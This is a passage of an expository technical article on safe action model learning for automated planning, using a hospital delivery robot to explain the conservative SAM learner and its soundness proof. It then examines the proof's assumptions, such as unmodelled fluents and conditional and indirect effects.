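# What plan soundness under a conservatively learned action model does not guarantee

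## How a conservative learner builds an action model from recorded executions

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing a sequence of actions to reach a goal. A planner works from a written description of what each action needs and what it changes. Safe action model learning is a family of methods that produce this description from recordings of successful past executions, cautiously enough that every plan built on it provably runs and reaches its goal. The proof holds only under certain conditions, and "safe" here means only that a plan will not fail, so a safe plan can still do damage.

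### What a planner takes in and gives out

Planners still usually describe an action as *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) did, by a name with parameters, a set of preconditions and a set of effects. Nilsson and Fikes designed *STRIPS* at the Stanford Research Institute as a problem solver for a robot that had to find its way around and push boxes.

A delivery robot serves a hospital with three rooms: a pharmacy, a corridor and a ward. A doorway joins each pair of rooms, so the robot can reach the ward directly or by way of the corridor. Each doorway has two leaves, one for each direction of travel. Four kinds of yes-or-no fact describe this world:

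- robot-at(x): the robot is in room x
- open(x,y): the leaf for going from x to y is open
- in(p,x): package p lies in room x
- holding(p): the robot is carrying package p

Planning researchers call such a fact a fluent, because actions can change it. A literal is a fluent or its negation, such as "open(pharmacy, ward)" or "not open(pharmacy, ward)". With a single package, a box of medicine, the hospital's fluent vocabulary has thirteen fluents: three for the robot's position, six for the door leaves, three for the box's position and one for whether the robot has the box. A state is a set of thirteen literals, one for each fluent, and the planner cannot represent anything that these fluents leave out.

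The robot has four actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| open-door(x,y) | robot-at(x) | open(x,y) |
| move(x,y) | robot-at(x), open(x,y) | robot-at(y), not robot-at(x) |
| pick(p,x) | robot-at(x), in(p,x) | holding(p), not in(p,x) |
| drop(p,x) | robot-at(x), holding(p) | in(p,x), not holding(p) |

A table like this is an action model. An action can run in any state that contains all of its preconditions. The next state contains all of the action's effects, plus every old literal that the effects do not contradict. Nilsson and Fikes adopted this last convention to avoid proving, after each step, that objects the robot had not touched were still in place. When the robot crosses the corridor with the box, holding(box) stays true because none of move's effects contradict it.

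A planner takes the action model, a starting state and a goal, which is a set of literals that should hold at the end. It returns a plan, which is a sequence of actions that can run in order from the starting state and end in a state that contains the goal. Suppose the robot and the box start in the pharmacy with every door shut, and the goal is in(box, ward). One plan is pick(box, pharmacy), open-door(pharmacy, ward), move(pharmacy, ward), drop(box, ward).

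### Why learn the model, and why only from successes

Someone has to write that table. Writing out four actions takes a minute, but planning researchers describe the job for real domains as notoriously hard, and the results contain errors. Repairing these errors is a research topic. In one approach, a user supplies test plans that should work and others that should fail, and a program edits the action model until it agrees with them. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, used language models with downloadable weights to do the editing. The best one scored 0.87 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.49 for an older symbolic method. But the action models it repaired passed only 82% of the tests on average, and 6% in one domain.

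An action model can also be learned from recordings. A person drives the robot while sensors log the states and actions, and a program infers the model from the log. *Efficient Learning of Action Schemas and Web-Service Descriptions* (Walsh and Littman, 2008) gives a theoretical reason to favor this approach. It shows that an agent cannot efficiently learn STRIPS actions in general from its own experience alone, but can if a teacher provides solution traces on demand.

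Many learning methods still allow for mistakes during learning. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes a system that keeps several candidate models, tries the action on which their predictions differ most, and records whether it worked. When a robot arm in a laboratory fails at an action, the failure provides another data point.

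In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) wanted to avoid failures entirely. Their example is a team of nano-robots sent into a human body to identify a medical target and deliver a drug. The robots probably have too little computing power to replan after a failure, and a failed delivery leaves the patient uncured. They also cannot explore, since an exploratory action might fail, so the learner has to rely on plans that others have already executed successfully. In *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024) add autonomous vehicles, high-end robotics and medical treatment planning as settings where a failed execution is unacceptable or very costly.

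A successful run shows what an action changed but reveals much less about what it required, because any fact that was true when the action was taken could have been a precondition. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) describes the extreme case, a model with all the right effects and no preconditions. No recording of successes can contradict this model, but a planner that used it for the hospital robot would send the robot through shut doors.

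Many models are compatible with the recordings, so a learner has to pick one. Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, treat the compatible models as a range with two ends. The optimistic end allows an action wherever no recorded failure rules it out, which helps to judge whether a plan might exist. The pessimistic end allows an action only where the recordings prove that it can run. Conservative learners take the pessimistic end, which they can find even if the recordings contain no failed attempts.

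### Three rules and a procedure

A trace, which the papers call a "trajectory", is a recorded execution in which states and actions alternate. It contains one triplet ⟨s, a, s′⟩ for each action, where s is the state before action a and s′ is the state after it. Every recorded state includes a value for every fluent.

Juba and colleagues state three inference rules, which are the definition of running an action read backwards:

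- Not a precondition: if a literal is missing from s, it is not a precondition of a. The action ran without it.
- Not an effect: if a literal is missing from s′, it is not an effect of a. An effect would have been there.
- Must be an effect: if a literal is in s′ and missing from s, it is an effect of a. By the STRIPS convention nothing else could have changed it.

Applied to all the recorded uses of an action, the rules fence in the truth from both sides. Stern and Juba write the result as a pair of bounds:

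- no literals at all ⊆ preconditions of a ⊆ literals in every recorded state before a
- literals that a newly made true in some triplet ⊆ effects of a ⊆ literals in every recorded state after a

The conservative model takes the upper bound for an action's preconditions and the lower bound for its effects. It requires every condition that held before each recorded execution of the action, and it includes only the effects observed in those executions.

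SAM learning, short for Safe Action Model learning, computes this model in one pass over the data:

1. For each action that occurs in the traces, list every literal as a precondition and leave the effects empty.
2. Take a triplet. Delete from the action's preconditions every literal that is missing from the state before.
3. Add to the action's effects every literal that is in the state after and missing from the state before.
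4. Go on to the next triplet until none are left, then hand the finished model to an ordinary planner.

The starting list of preconditions requires both open(pharmacy, ward) and its negation. No state contains both, so the action cannot run anywhere, which is right for an action with no recorded use. One triplet removes every contradiction, because it cuts the list down to the literals of a single real state. Later triplets can only remove preconditions and add effects. The order of the triplets doesn't matter, because the preconditions are the literals shared by all the recorded states before the action, and the effects are all the recorded changes combined. The procedure never uses the not-an-effect rule, because it starts with no effects and adds only those it has to.

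### One rule for every room

Stern and Juba's original version treats move(pharmacy, corridor) and move(corridor, ward) as unrelated actions, so it generalises slowly. Suppose a single recording shows the robot going from the pharmacy to the corridor with the box on board. The state before the move has thirteen literals, so the learned move(pharmacy, corridor) has thirteen preconditions, including holding(box). The learned model therefore allows this move only when the robot is holding the box. Similarly, in their own example with a truck and a package, the truck's move depends on where the package is after one trace, until another trace removes the requirement.

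Juba and colleagues fixed this with lifted actions. A lifted action has parameters in place of particular objects, as move(x,y) does in the table above, so every recorded move between two rooms counts as evidence about it. Only literals about the action's parameters are candidates for its preconditions and effects. The box is not a parameter of move, so holding(box) is not a candidate. Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues (2023) give another example in *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models*. For an action that moves workers from one farm to another, the only candidate literals are that the first farm adjoins the second, that the second adjoins the first, and the negations of both.

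Learning a lifted model takes much less data. In a logistics example by Juba and colleagues, a single trace of a truck driving from A to B and then to C yields the complete lifted model of driving. The unlifted learner would need at least ten triplets to cover that small domain, one for each combination of action and objects. Its model would also be useless once a new object appeared, whereas the lifted model would still apply.

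Lifting adds two assumptions. The first is that an action changes nothing outside its parameters. Jewett and colleagues describe a robot that breaks this assumption when it wipes a plate with a sponge and knocks a soda can off the plate, because the can is not a parameter of wiping. The second is that each parameter stands for a different object. If an action A(x,y) is recorded with the same object in both places, and some property of that object becomes true, the learner cannot tell whether the action gives the property to x, to y or to both. Juba and colleagues offer an extended version of the learner for such data, which splits the ambiguous action into narrower actions, each usable only where its outcome is certain.

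### The robot's model of move, by hand

Two recordings of the hospital robot are enough to watch the procedure work.

In trace 1, the robot delivers a box to the ward. The robot and the box start in the pharmacy, and every door is shut. The actions are pick(box, pharmacy), open-door(pharmacy, corridor), move(pharmacy, corridor), open-door(corridor, ward), move(corridor, ward) and drop(box, ward).

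Trace 2 covers the start of the return trip, from the state where the delivery ended. Its actions are open-door(ward, corridor) and move(ward, corridor).

The candidate preconditions for move(x,y) are the eight literals that can be built from robot-at and open with x and y, leaving out doors from a room into itself. The table shows whether each one held just before each recorded move.

| Candidate precondition | Pharmacy to corridor (trace 1) | Corridor to ward (trace 1) | Ward to corridor (trace 2) | Result |
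|---|---|---|---|---|
| robot-at(x) | yes | yes | yes | stays |
| not robot-at(x) | no | no | no | out |
| robot-at(y) | no | no | no | out |
| not robot-at(y) | yes | yes | yes | stays |
| open(x,y) | yes | yes | yes | stays |
| not open(x,y) | no | no | no | out |
| open(y,x) | no | no | yes | out |
| not open(y,x) | yes | yes | no | out after trace 2 |

The first move is enough to determine the effects, and the later moves add none. When the robot made that move, robot-at(corridor) became true and robot-at(pharmacy) became false, so move(x,y) gets the effects robot-at(y) and not robot-at(x).

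After trace 1, the model of move has four preconditions: robot-at(x), not robot-at(y), open(x,y) and not open(y,x). The last is unnecessary. It lets the robot go through a doorway only if the leaf for the opposite direction is shut, and the learner included it because nobody had yet opened both leaves of the same doorway. The model of open-door has the same unnecessary precondition for the same reason.

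The needless condition can make plans longer or rule them out. Suppose the robot has just made its delivery and must return to the corridor. The leaf it came in through is still open, so under the model the robot cannot open the one beside it. A planner using the model would send the robot the long way round: open-door(ward, pharmacy), move(ward, pharmacy), move(pharmacy, corridor). If a cleaner had propped every leaf open, the planner would find no plan, even though nothing would block the robot.

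In trace 2, the operator opened the leaf from the ward to the corridor while the opposite leaf was open, then drove through. The condition "not open(y,x)" was therefore false before both steps, so the not-a-precondition rule removes it from both actions. Move now requires robot-at(x), not robot-at(y) and open(x,y).

The learned precondition still has one literal that the real model lacks, not robot-at(y). No further recording will remove it, because a robot is never in two rooms at once. For the same reason, it never rules out an action that the real model allows. The learned open-door also has an extra precondition, that the door is not already open. A trace in which somebody opened an open door would remove it.

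## What the soundness proof assumes and what it concludes

The hospital robot's learned action models have stricter preconditions than the real actions. The soundness guarantee still holds with errors of this kind, but not with any other kind.

### The definition

Juba and colleagues define safety as a relation between two action models, M′ and M, that share the same actions and fluents. Write pre_M(a) for the preconditions that M lists for action a, and a_M(s) for the state that M predicts when a runs in state s. Then M′ is safe with respect to M if the following holds for every state s and every action a:

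pre_M′(a) ⊆ s → (pre_M(a) ⊆ s and a_M′(s) = a_M(s))

An action model M′ is safe with respect to a model M if, in every state where M′ allows an action, M also allows it and both predict the same next state. A model is called "safe" without qualification if it is safe with respect to M*, the real action model.

The definition constrains M′ only where M′ allows an action, so a model that forbids every action everywhere is safe but useless. M′ may also list different effects from M as long as it predicts the same resulting state, and the proof relies on this. But the condition covers every state that the vocabulary can express, including states that no recording reached, so testing a model on a sample of situations cannot establish that it is safe.

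Aineto and Scala call nearly the same property "sound". Their definition requires that every triplet that can occur under M′ can also occur under M, and a footnote equates this with the older term "safeness". "Soundness" has a weaker meaning in the result for FAMA, an earlier learning program. As Juba and colleagues point out, that result only means that the learned model fits the recordings, so plans built on it can still fail.

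### The proof, step by step

Stern and Juba proved in 2017 that the conservative learner always produces a safe model, and Juba and colleagues extended the proof to lifted actions. Take any action with at least one recorded run. (The learned model never allows the others, so there is nothing to prove about them.)

Step 1 is that the learned preconditions contain all the real ones. The learner starts with every literal on the list and deletes one only if it was missing from a state in which the action ran. A real precondition is never missing from such a state. So the real preconditions all survive, and any state that satisfies the learned list satisfies the real one. (Two sentences of the printed proof give this inclusion backwards, but the displayed formula is right.)

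This step assumes that an action's real preconditions are literals from the vocabulary, joined by "and". Suppose the robot can go through a doorway if it carries a key card or if a porter has unlocked the door, and the vocabulary has a fluent for each condition. One recording shows the robot going through a locked door with a card, so the learner deletes "unlocked" from the preconditions. Another shows it going through an unlocked door without a card, so the learner deletes "has card". The learned model then allows plans in which the robot goes through a locked door without a card. The step also assumes correct sensor readings, because if a sensor reports an open door as shut even once as the robot goes through, the learner permanently deletes a real precondition.

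Step 2 is that every learned effect is real. The learner adds a literal to an action's effects only if the literal was false before the action and true after it. If nothing but the action can change the world, the action must have caused the change.

The proof assumes that literals change only as a result of action effects, which Juba and colleagues state in a footnote. If a nurse pulls open the opposite leaf while the robot is crossing a doorway, the learner lists the opened leaf as an effect of move, and the planner will then expect the way back to open by itself. The proof also assumes that effects are deterministic and unconditional, so that a change seen once happens every time. For lifted actions, it also assumes that each parameter stands for a different object.

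Step 3 deals with real effects that the learner missed. Suppose the only recorded use of open-door was on a door that was already open. Nothing changed, so the learner gave the action no effect. But the same recording leaves open(x,y) among the preconditions, so the learned model allows open-door only on open doors. It correctly predicts that they stay open, but a robot can't use it to plan how to open a shut door.

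The general argument runs the same way. Let l be a real effect that is missing from the learned effects.

- After every recorded run, l was true, because a deterministic effect always happens.
- Before every recorded run, l was also true. Otherwise the learner would have seen it change and added it.
- So the learner never deleted l from the preconditions.
- Whenever the learned model allows the action, l therefore holds already. The real action makes l true, the learned action leaves it alone, and the next state is the same.

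None of the learned effects can undo l, because they are all real effects and a real action does not make l both true and false. The argument again uses complete observation and determinism. If an effect happened only sometimes, its literal could be false before and after the action in every recording, and the learner would miss it.

Surplus preconditions are therefore useful, because they compensate for missing effects. If someone deleted open(x,y) from the preconditions of the learned open-door, reasonably thinking that a door need not already be open to be opened, the model would wrongly predict that a shut door stays shut after the action.

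A short induction extends the result from single actions to whole plans. The learned model allows the plan's first action in the starting state, so the action can actually be executed and produces the predicted state. The learned model allows the next action in that state, and so on until the plan reaches the predicted final state, which contains the goal. Stern and Juba state this as a corollary, which also requires that the starting state given to the planner is the true one.

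The proof assumes nothing about how many traces there are or how typical they are, so the guarantee holds after one trace just as it does after a thousand. More traces only make the planner more likely to find a plan, which a separate result about approximate completeness covers.

### Stated and unstated assumptions

Juba and colleagues list their simplifying assumptions in one paragraph:

- Actions have deterministic effects.
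- The agent observes states completely.
- The agent can recognise each action and fluent it observes, including which objects fill which parameters.
- Preconditions and effects are conjunctions of literals.
- No effect depends on a further condition.

They consider these assumptions reasonable in digital environments, such as video games, and in places with reliable sensors, such as warehouses designed for robots to navigate. This is easy to accept for a video game, since the computer's memory holds the whole state. It is harder to accept for a warehouse, because even perfectly reliable sensors measure only what they were installed to measure.

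Researchers have found ways to relax several of these assumptions. Juba and colleagues sketch an extension to "or" preconditions with up to k alternatives, which would handle the key card but require more recordings. Mordoch and colleagues handle conditional effects, but the user has to state in advance how many literals a condition can contain. They prove that without such a limit, a learner may need exponentially many recordings. *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* (Deng and Juba, 2026) covers actions with a few possible outcomes. Juba and colleagues also expect that a learner could cope with some kinds of sensor noise if the guarantee only had to hold with high probability.

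The proof depends equally on assumptions missing from the list. The biggest is that a real action model, M*, exists in the chosen vocabulary. The formal statement of the problem includes M* from the start and assumes that the recordings follow it. Juba and colleagues mention in their introduction that the 2017 algorithm is sound provided a STRIPS model captures the environment, and Aineto and Scala call this a working assumption. It is a strong one, since for the hospital it means that thirteen yes-or-no facts determine whether each action will work and what it will change. If a wet floor can stop the robot, the wet floor is an unmodelled fluent, a fact that affects the outcome but is not in the vocabulary. In that case, no M* exists in this vocabulary for the learned model to be safe with respect to.

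The real action model must also stay the same. Stern and Juba say only that all their traces come from one "fixed planning domain". Amir and Chang (2008), in *Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models*, are more explicit about their own learner, writing that action models "do not change with time". If a hospital's maintenance crew fits a new lock on the ward door, traces recorded last month no longer describe how the door works.

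Finally, the planner needs the correct starting state and goal, which the safe learning papers treat as inputs to the problem. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) proves a soundness theorem for robots whose plans come from a large AI model, and the theorem's stated assumptions include a correct initial record of the facts. They also include a limit on outside events, which may change only facts that the robot measures again just before each check and each action. The theorem needs no assumption about the planner. Even if the planner hallucinates, the robot won't take an irreversible step on a false precondition, because only physical measurements update its record. A plan from a safe action model has no such checks, so its guarantee relies on one reading of the starting state through to the last action.

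### Valid, executable, goal-reaching, harmless

Four claims about a plan are easy to run together:

1. The plan is valid in the learned model.
2. The plan can run in the real environment.
3. The plan reaches its goal there.
4. The plan does no harm.

The planner checks validity by calculation. Given the assumptions, the theorem then establishes that the plan can run and reaches its goal. Harm is not part of the definition, the proof or the conclusion.

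Suppose the robot's plan is to pick up the box in the pharmacy, open the door to the ward, drive through and drop the box. Every action works and the medicine arrives, but the pharmacy door is left open, so any patient can walk in and take medicine. The literal open(pharmacy, ward) is in the model's vocabulary, and the model correctly predicted that it would be true at the end, but the goal didn't require the door to be shut.

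Under the definition Mordoch and colleagues use, a safe action model can allow a harmful treatment if it correctly predicts the harm. Yet they describe a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type, and write that a safe action model would never permit the treatment in these cases. The model their method learns does rule out the treatment for such patients as long as the recordings contain none of them. Once the recordings contain enough reactions to identify what triggers them, the model allows the treatment and lists the reaction as an effect. Whether a patient gets the medicine then depends on whether somebody has told the planner to avoid allergic reactions.

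The same paper gives a better reason for the word "safe". If a user adds an ordinary safety rule at the planning stage, the rule also holds during real execution, because predicted and real states agree at every step. For example, a hospital could forbid plans in which the leaf from the pharmacy to the ward is ever open. The planner would send the robot through the corridor, and the real leaf would stay shut. This benefit depends on someone thinking of the rule and on the vocabulary being able to express it. In other fields, "safe" often refers to the rule itself. Mordoch and colleagues note that in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and reward, safety usually means keeping some measure of the current state above a threshold.

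### Why a safe learner cannot allow more

Under the model learned after trace 1, the robot could go through a doorway only if the opposite leaf was shut. A smarter algorithm would not necessarily have avoided this apparent mistake.

But in a second hospital, the doors might jam if both leaves are open. Trace 1 would look exactly the same there, since nobody opened both leaves. A learner that drops the condition after trace 1 would be right about the first hospital but would send the robot into a jammed door in the second. Without more information, the learner can't distinguish the two hospitals, so it has to keep the condition to guarantee safety.

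Juba and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They call one model at least as strong as another if it admits every trace that the other admits, and their theorem is that the conservative model is at least as strong as any safe model consistent with the recordings. As printed, this is an overstatement, because the real action model is also safe and consistent with the recordings, and it usually allows more than the learned one. The paper's introduction accurately describes the learned model as the strongest that the recordings can prove safe.

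Aineto and Scala state this version exactly. A learner does not know M*, but it does know that M* is among the models consistent with the recordings. So they require the learned model to be sound with respect to every consistent model. (This is where their property differs from that of Juba and colleagues, who compare the learned model with M* alone.) The proof that the conservative model is the best possible has two parts:

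- The conservative model is sound with respect to every consistent model. The argument is the three-step proof again, with each consistent model taking a turn in the place of M*.
- The conservative model is itself consistent with the recordings. So any rival that is sound with respect to every consistent model must be sound with respect to this one, and can't allow anything that it forbids.

A learner can therefore get more plans from the same recordings only by giving up the guarantee or assuming more about the world. With lifting, for example, the learner assumes that all doorways work alike.

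### Does it matter that the theorem is conditional?

One objection is that listing the soundness theorem's conditions only restates the theorem and does not criticize it, because every theorem is conditional. Pythagoras's theorem, for example, fails on a sphere, and nobody considers that a flaw.

Computer scientists had this argument about proofs of program correctness in the late 1980s. The philosopher James Fetzer had argued that no proof can guarantee how a program will perform, because a running program is a physical process. In an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989) replied that Fetzer was attacking a "straw man", since nobody had promised an absolute guarantee and many technical papers carefully described the limits of verification. Fetzer answered on the same pages that conclusive proofs apply only to abstract structures, and that methods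 for physical systems are never conclusive.

Paulson (2025) defends verification in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, arguing that Fetzer's point only works against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. Physicists often prove theorems about models of the world, and the results are useful. But Paulson adds that every simplifying assumption has to be "addressed somehow", if not by proof.

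seL4 is an operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Its developers' *What the Proofs Assume* says that "assumptions are not limitations or problems". Anyone who wants to trust the kernel can examine a short list of assumptions instead of thousands of lines of code. The list includes about 340 lines of ARM assembly code, which engineers have reviewed by hand. The developers also concede that some assumptions about the physical world always remain, which people have to validate by other means.

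The objection is right about the logic, but it does not help a hospital decide whether to trust a plan. That depends on whether the conditions are true, and they are conditions on the building, the sensors and the staff. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) gives the classic case. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen, and the radar was picking up its reflection. Smith argues that a correctness proof would probably not have caught this. Such a proof compares a program with a specification, and people write both using the same model of the world, so if the model leaves out the moon, the proof does too. Smith wanted to call the result "relative consistency" instead of correctness.

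The soundness theorem for learned action models fits that description. It compares the learned model with M*, and both are lists of literals over the same vocabulary. Nobody writes M* down, so engineers cannot review it as they can the seL4 specification. They also cannot find a missing fact by studying the learned model. If the vocabulary leaves out wet floors, the recorded states, learned preconditions and plan leave them out too, and the finished table looks the same as it would for a hospital where floors never get wet.

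*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) argues that in proofs of computer security, the condition tying the proved model to the deployed system "cannot be treated as background", because an adversary will test it. A hospital robot may have no adversary, but its planner searches for any sequence of actions that works in the learned model, and this search can steer plans toward the model's mistakes. For example, if the model wrongly includes a door that opens by itself, a planner looking for the shortest plan will tend to send the robot through it.

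The recordings do reveal some violations. Aineto and Scala's algorithm tracks all the models that fit the data, and if none remain, either the readings were wrong or the true model lies outside the format. No model fits, for example, if dropping the box puts it in the room in one recording but not in another. SAM learning would build a model from the same two recordings without detecting the conflict, because it never uses the rule for ruling out effects. For preconditions, even Aineto and Scala's check needs recorded failures, since an empty list of preconditions fits any set of successful runs.

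## When the vocabulary omits a fact that decides whether an action works

SAM learning treats every fluent in its vocabulary as a possible precondition of an action until a successful execution rules it out, and the soundness proof depends on this. If the vocabulary has no fluent for a fact, the learned model cannot include that fact as a precondition, even if the action fails without it.

### A floor that was dry in every trace

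Suppose the hospital robot slips and stops if it drives onto a wet floor. The real move(x,y) then requires robot-at(x), open(x,y) and a dry floor in room y. The floors were dry when the operator recorded the two traces, and none of the thirteen fluents describes floors. The learned move therefore still has the preconditions robot-at(x), not robot-at(y) and open(x,y).

One morning a cleaner mops the ward. The planner's starting state is correct for all thirteen fluents, but none of them records whether the floor is wet. The planner returns the usual plan, which is to pick up the box, open the door, drive through and drop the box. The robot skids and stops in the ward doorway with the medicine still on board.

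The proof fails at its first step, which requires the learned preconditions to include all the real ones. "The ward floor is dry" was not a literal, so it was never on the starting list, and the final list lacks this real precondition even though the learner followed its rules correctly.

Adding a fluent dry(x) for each room would have prevented the failed delivery, even with the same recorded behavior. The log would have three more columns, for a total of sixteen fluents, and the number of candidate preconditions for move would rise from eight to twelve. Every recorded move began with both floors dry, so the learner would keep both dry(x) and dry(y) as preconditions. On the morning of the mopping, the planner would then report that it has no plan.

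More recordings of the old kind would not help. Another thousand deliveries over dry floors would leave the learned table unchanged, and the learner receives only successful runs, so its data would not include a delivery that failed on a wet floor.

The guarantee still holds on dry days. The thirteen fluents then determine what each action needs and changes, so a real action model exists and the theorem applies to it. But the requirement that the floor be dry appears in neither the model nor the plan, so whoever sends the robot out has no prompt to check the floor.

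### When a hidden fact changes the outcome

An unmodelled fluent can also change what an action does while leaving it executable. Suppose every door has a spring closer that porters can switch on or off. When the closer is on, the door swings shut as soon as the robot is through. The vocabulary has open(x,y) but nothing about closers.

If the closers were off in all the traces, the leaf was open before and after every recorded move. The learner therefore deletes "not open(x,y)" from the preconditions and never adds it to the effects. Step 3 of the proof shows that a missed effect is harmless, but its argument covers only effects that happen every time. It doesn't apply here because the leaf closes only when the closer is on, and the model wrongly predicts that the leaf will stay open.

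Now suppose the closers were on in all the traces. The learner records "not open(x,y)" as an effect of move. The robot has no action for shutting a door, so a planner asked to deliver the box and leave the pharmacy shut will rely on the closer. If a porter has switched it off, every action in the plan runs but the pharmacy stays open. Here step 2 fails because the change in the traces, though real, depended on the closer being on, which the log did not record.

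### Effects on objects that the action does not mention

Juba and colleagues let a lifted action affect only its own parameters. A lifted model can therefore express that move(x,y) shuts the door between x and y behind the robot, but not that it shuts any other door.

Suppose the hospital has fire doors, and whenever the robot leaves a room, every door leaf leading into that room shuts. When the robot goes from the corridor to the ward, the leaf from the pharmacy to the corridor closes. The log has a fluent for this leaf, and the recordings show it closing. But the pharmacy is not a parameter of move(corridor, ward), so the lifted learner doesn't consider the change, and its model predicts that the leaf stays open.

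The hospital forbids the robot to open the door from the pharmacy to the ward. It wants the robot to take the box to the ward and leave the door from the pharmacy to the corridor open, so that a nurse with a trolley can follow. The planner sends the robot through the corridor. Every action executes, but the nurse finds a shut door.

The vocabulary can describe the result, so it is not the problem here. Stern and Juba's unlifted learner would have recorded the change. A user could add a third parameter to `move` for the other room, but only after finding out about the fire doors.

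### What learning conditional effects repairs

Conditional-SAM, Mordoch and colleagues' learner, can learn effects that happen only under some condition. If the vocabulary has a fluent for closers, the learner can learn that move shuts the leaf when the closer is on. It assumes that the recordings are complete and noise-free, that a condition has at most n literals, with n set in advance, and that an action brings about any given literal under at most one condition.

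For each action and each literal, the learner starts with every combination of up to n literals as a possible condition for the action to make that literal true. If the literal is false after the action runs, the learner removes every combination that held beforehand, because the true condition would have produced the literal. If the literal newly becomes true, the learner removes every combination that did not hold beforehand. When several candidates are left, the learned model allows the action only in states where they all give the same result: none of them holds, all of them hold, or the literal is already true.

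Suppose the closers were on in every night-time recording and off in every daytime one, and the vocabulary has a fluent for night. The recordings then cannot separate "the closer is on" from "it is night". Because the learning is conservative about conditions too, the learned model lets the robot through an open door by day with the closer off and by night with it on, but forbids the two combinations that were never recorded.

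Mordoch and colleagues extend the learner to effects that apply to all objects of a type, whether or not those objects are parameters of the action. In their example, an elevator's stop action lets out every passenger bound for that floor, although the floor is the action's only parameter. "For every room z, the leaf from z to x shuts" has the same form, so the extended learner can handle the fire doors too. The user again has to set a limit in advance, this time on the number of extra variables.

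Any safe learner has to forbid an action where it meets a combination of facts it has not yet seen, because that combination might trigger an unwanted effect. The number of recordings it needs therefore grows exponentially with n. With the hospital's twenty-six literals, each literal of an unlifted action starts with 27 candidate conditions if n is 1, 352 if n is 2 and 2,952 if n is 3.

Conditional-SAM builds its candidate conditions only from literals that appear in the traces. If nobody logs the closers, "the closer is on" is never a candidate, however many recordings there are. The algorithm can even miss direct evidence that something is missing from the logs. Suppose the robot twice drives through an open door in identical logged states, and the leaf shuts behind it only once. The run where the leaf stayed open eliminates every candidate that held in that state, and the other run eliminates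 every candidate that did not, so none remain. The published procedure skips any literal with no candidates, so in the finished model driving through the door has no effect on the leaf and no extra precondition. A check for contradictions would have caught the conflict.

### The qualification problem and its relatives

People who wrote action models by hand ran into these difficulties decades earlier. In the late 1970s John McCarthy described the qualification problem, which is that the preconditions of a real action seem to have no end. To cross a river in a rowboat, you need oars that are unbroken and fit the rowlocks, a boat that doesn't leak, and so on. He proposed reasoning by default, which means assuming that nothing prevents the action unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

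SAM learning assumes that any fact in its vocabulary might prevent an action, which is the opposite of McCarthy's default assumption. For facts outside the vocabulary, it makes the same assumption as McCarthy, that nothing else prevents the action. However, a reasoner using McCarthy's default can withdraw its conclusion after learning that the boat leaks, whereas a planner with no fluent for wet floors cannot take a wet floor into account.

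The ramification problem is how to represent an action's indirect effects. Suppose a modeller writes that the move action changes the robot's position, but in this building a change of position also shuts fire doors. Listing every such effect under every action is impractical, so the modeller needs a way to derive them from general rules about the building. Indirect effects often involve objects that are not among the action's parameters, and a model that limits effects to those parameters cannot represent them.

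In 1991 Raymond Reiter proposed a compact way to state what an action leaves unchanged. He assumed that the modeller had listed, for each fluent, every way an action can make it true or false. One rule per fluent is then enough: the fluent is true after an action if the action makes it true, or if it was already true and the action does not make it false. STRIPS computes the next state with a rule of the same form.

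Reiter's modeller asserts that the list is complete, but in safe learning the list comes from recordings and nobody makes that assertion. Step 3 of the proof justifies omissions from the list only for effects that the format can express and that happen every time.

### When a set of symbols is enough for planning

In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) work out exactly which symbols a planner needs. They start from the robot's low-level states, such as camera images, map positions and joint angles. A symbol names a test on these states, and so the set of states that pass it. For example, the symbol for "the ward door is open" names all the states in which that door is open.

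Every skill o, such as driving through a door, comes with two things:

- its initiation set I(o), which contains the states from which the skill can run
- its image Im(X, o), which contains every state in which the robot might end up after running o from some state in the set X

A plan o₁, …, oₙ is feasible from a set Z₀ of possible starting states if the robot is certain to be able to run every step. If Zᵢ = Im(Zᵢ₋₁, oᵢ) for each step i, the plan is feasible if and only if Zᵢ₋₁ ⊆ I(oᵢ) for every i. The same test covers a goal if we treat the goal as a last skill that can run only in goal states.

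A vocabulary is sufficient for planning if it can express the initiation set of every skill and compute every image. Konidaris and colleagues argue that both abilities are also necessary, which would make any other correct test equivalent to this one.

The wet floor violates the requirement about initiation sets. Low-level states fall into groups according to the values of the hospital's thirteen fluents. Every group contains states with wet floors and states with dry ones, so no group lies wholly inside the set of states from which the robot can drive into the ward, and no collection of groups matches that set. A model in this vocabulary is safe in every weather only if it never allows move. The spring closers violate the requirement about images, since the thirteen fluents do not determine where the door leaf will be after a move.

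Whether a vocabulary is sufficient depends on the robot's skills. Konidaris and colleagues describe a robot that has to fetch a key and open a lock. If the robot has skills for approaching the key and the lock, picking up the key and using it, four yes-or-no facts are enough for planning, no matter how large the room is or how many sensors the robot has. If the hospital fitted its robot with tires that grip wet tiles, the thirteen fluents would be enough again. A vocabulary can be sufficient in this sense without a symbol for a patient asleep in the corridor, because sufficiency requires only that plans run and reach their goals.

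Konidaris and colleagues assume that a robot can tell whether a skill will run from its current state, but not from other states. A robot with a floor sensor could then stop at the ward door instead of skidding. But it would find out only partway through the plan that the next action won't work, which is what safe learning is meant to prevent.

### Can a robot invent the missing fact?

If people forget to name things, perhaps the robot can supply the names. Konidaris and colleagues build a vocabulary from the initiation sets and outcomes of the skills, which the robot learns by running them. Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWrapper*, give the job of proposing symbols to a large AI model, GPT-5, which looks at the robot's camera images. The system begins with no predicates at all. (A predicate is a fluent with its objects left open, such as open(x,y).)

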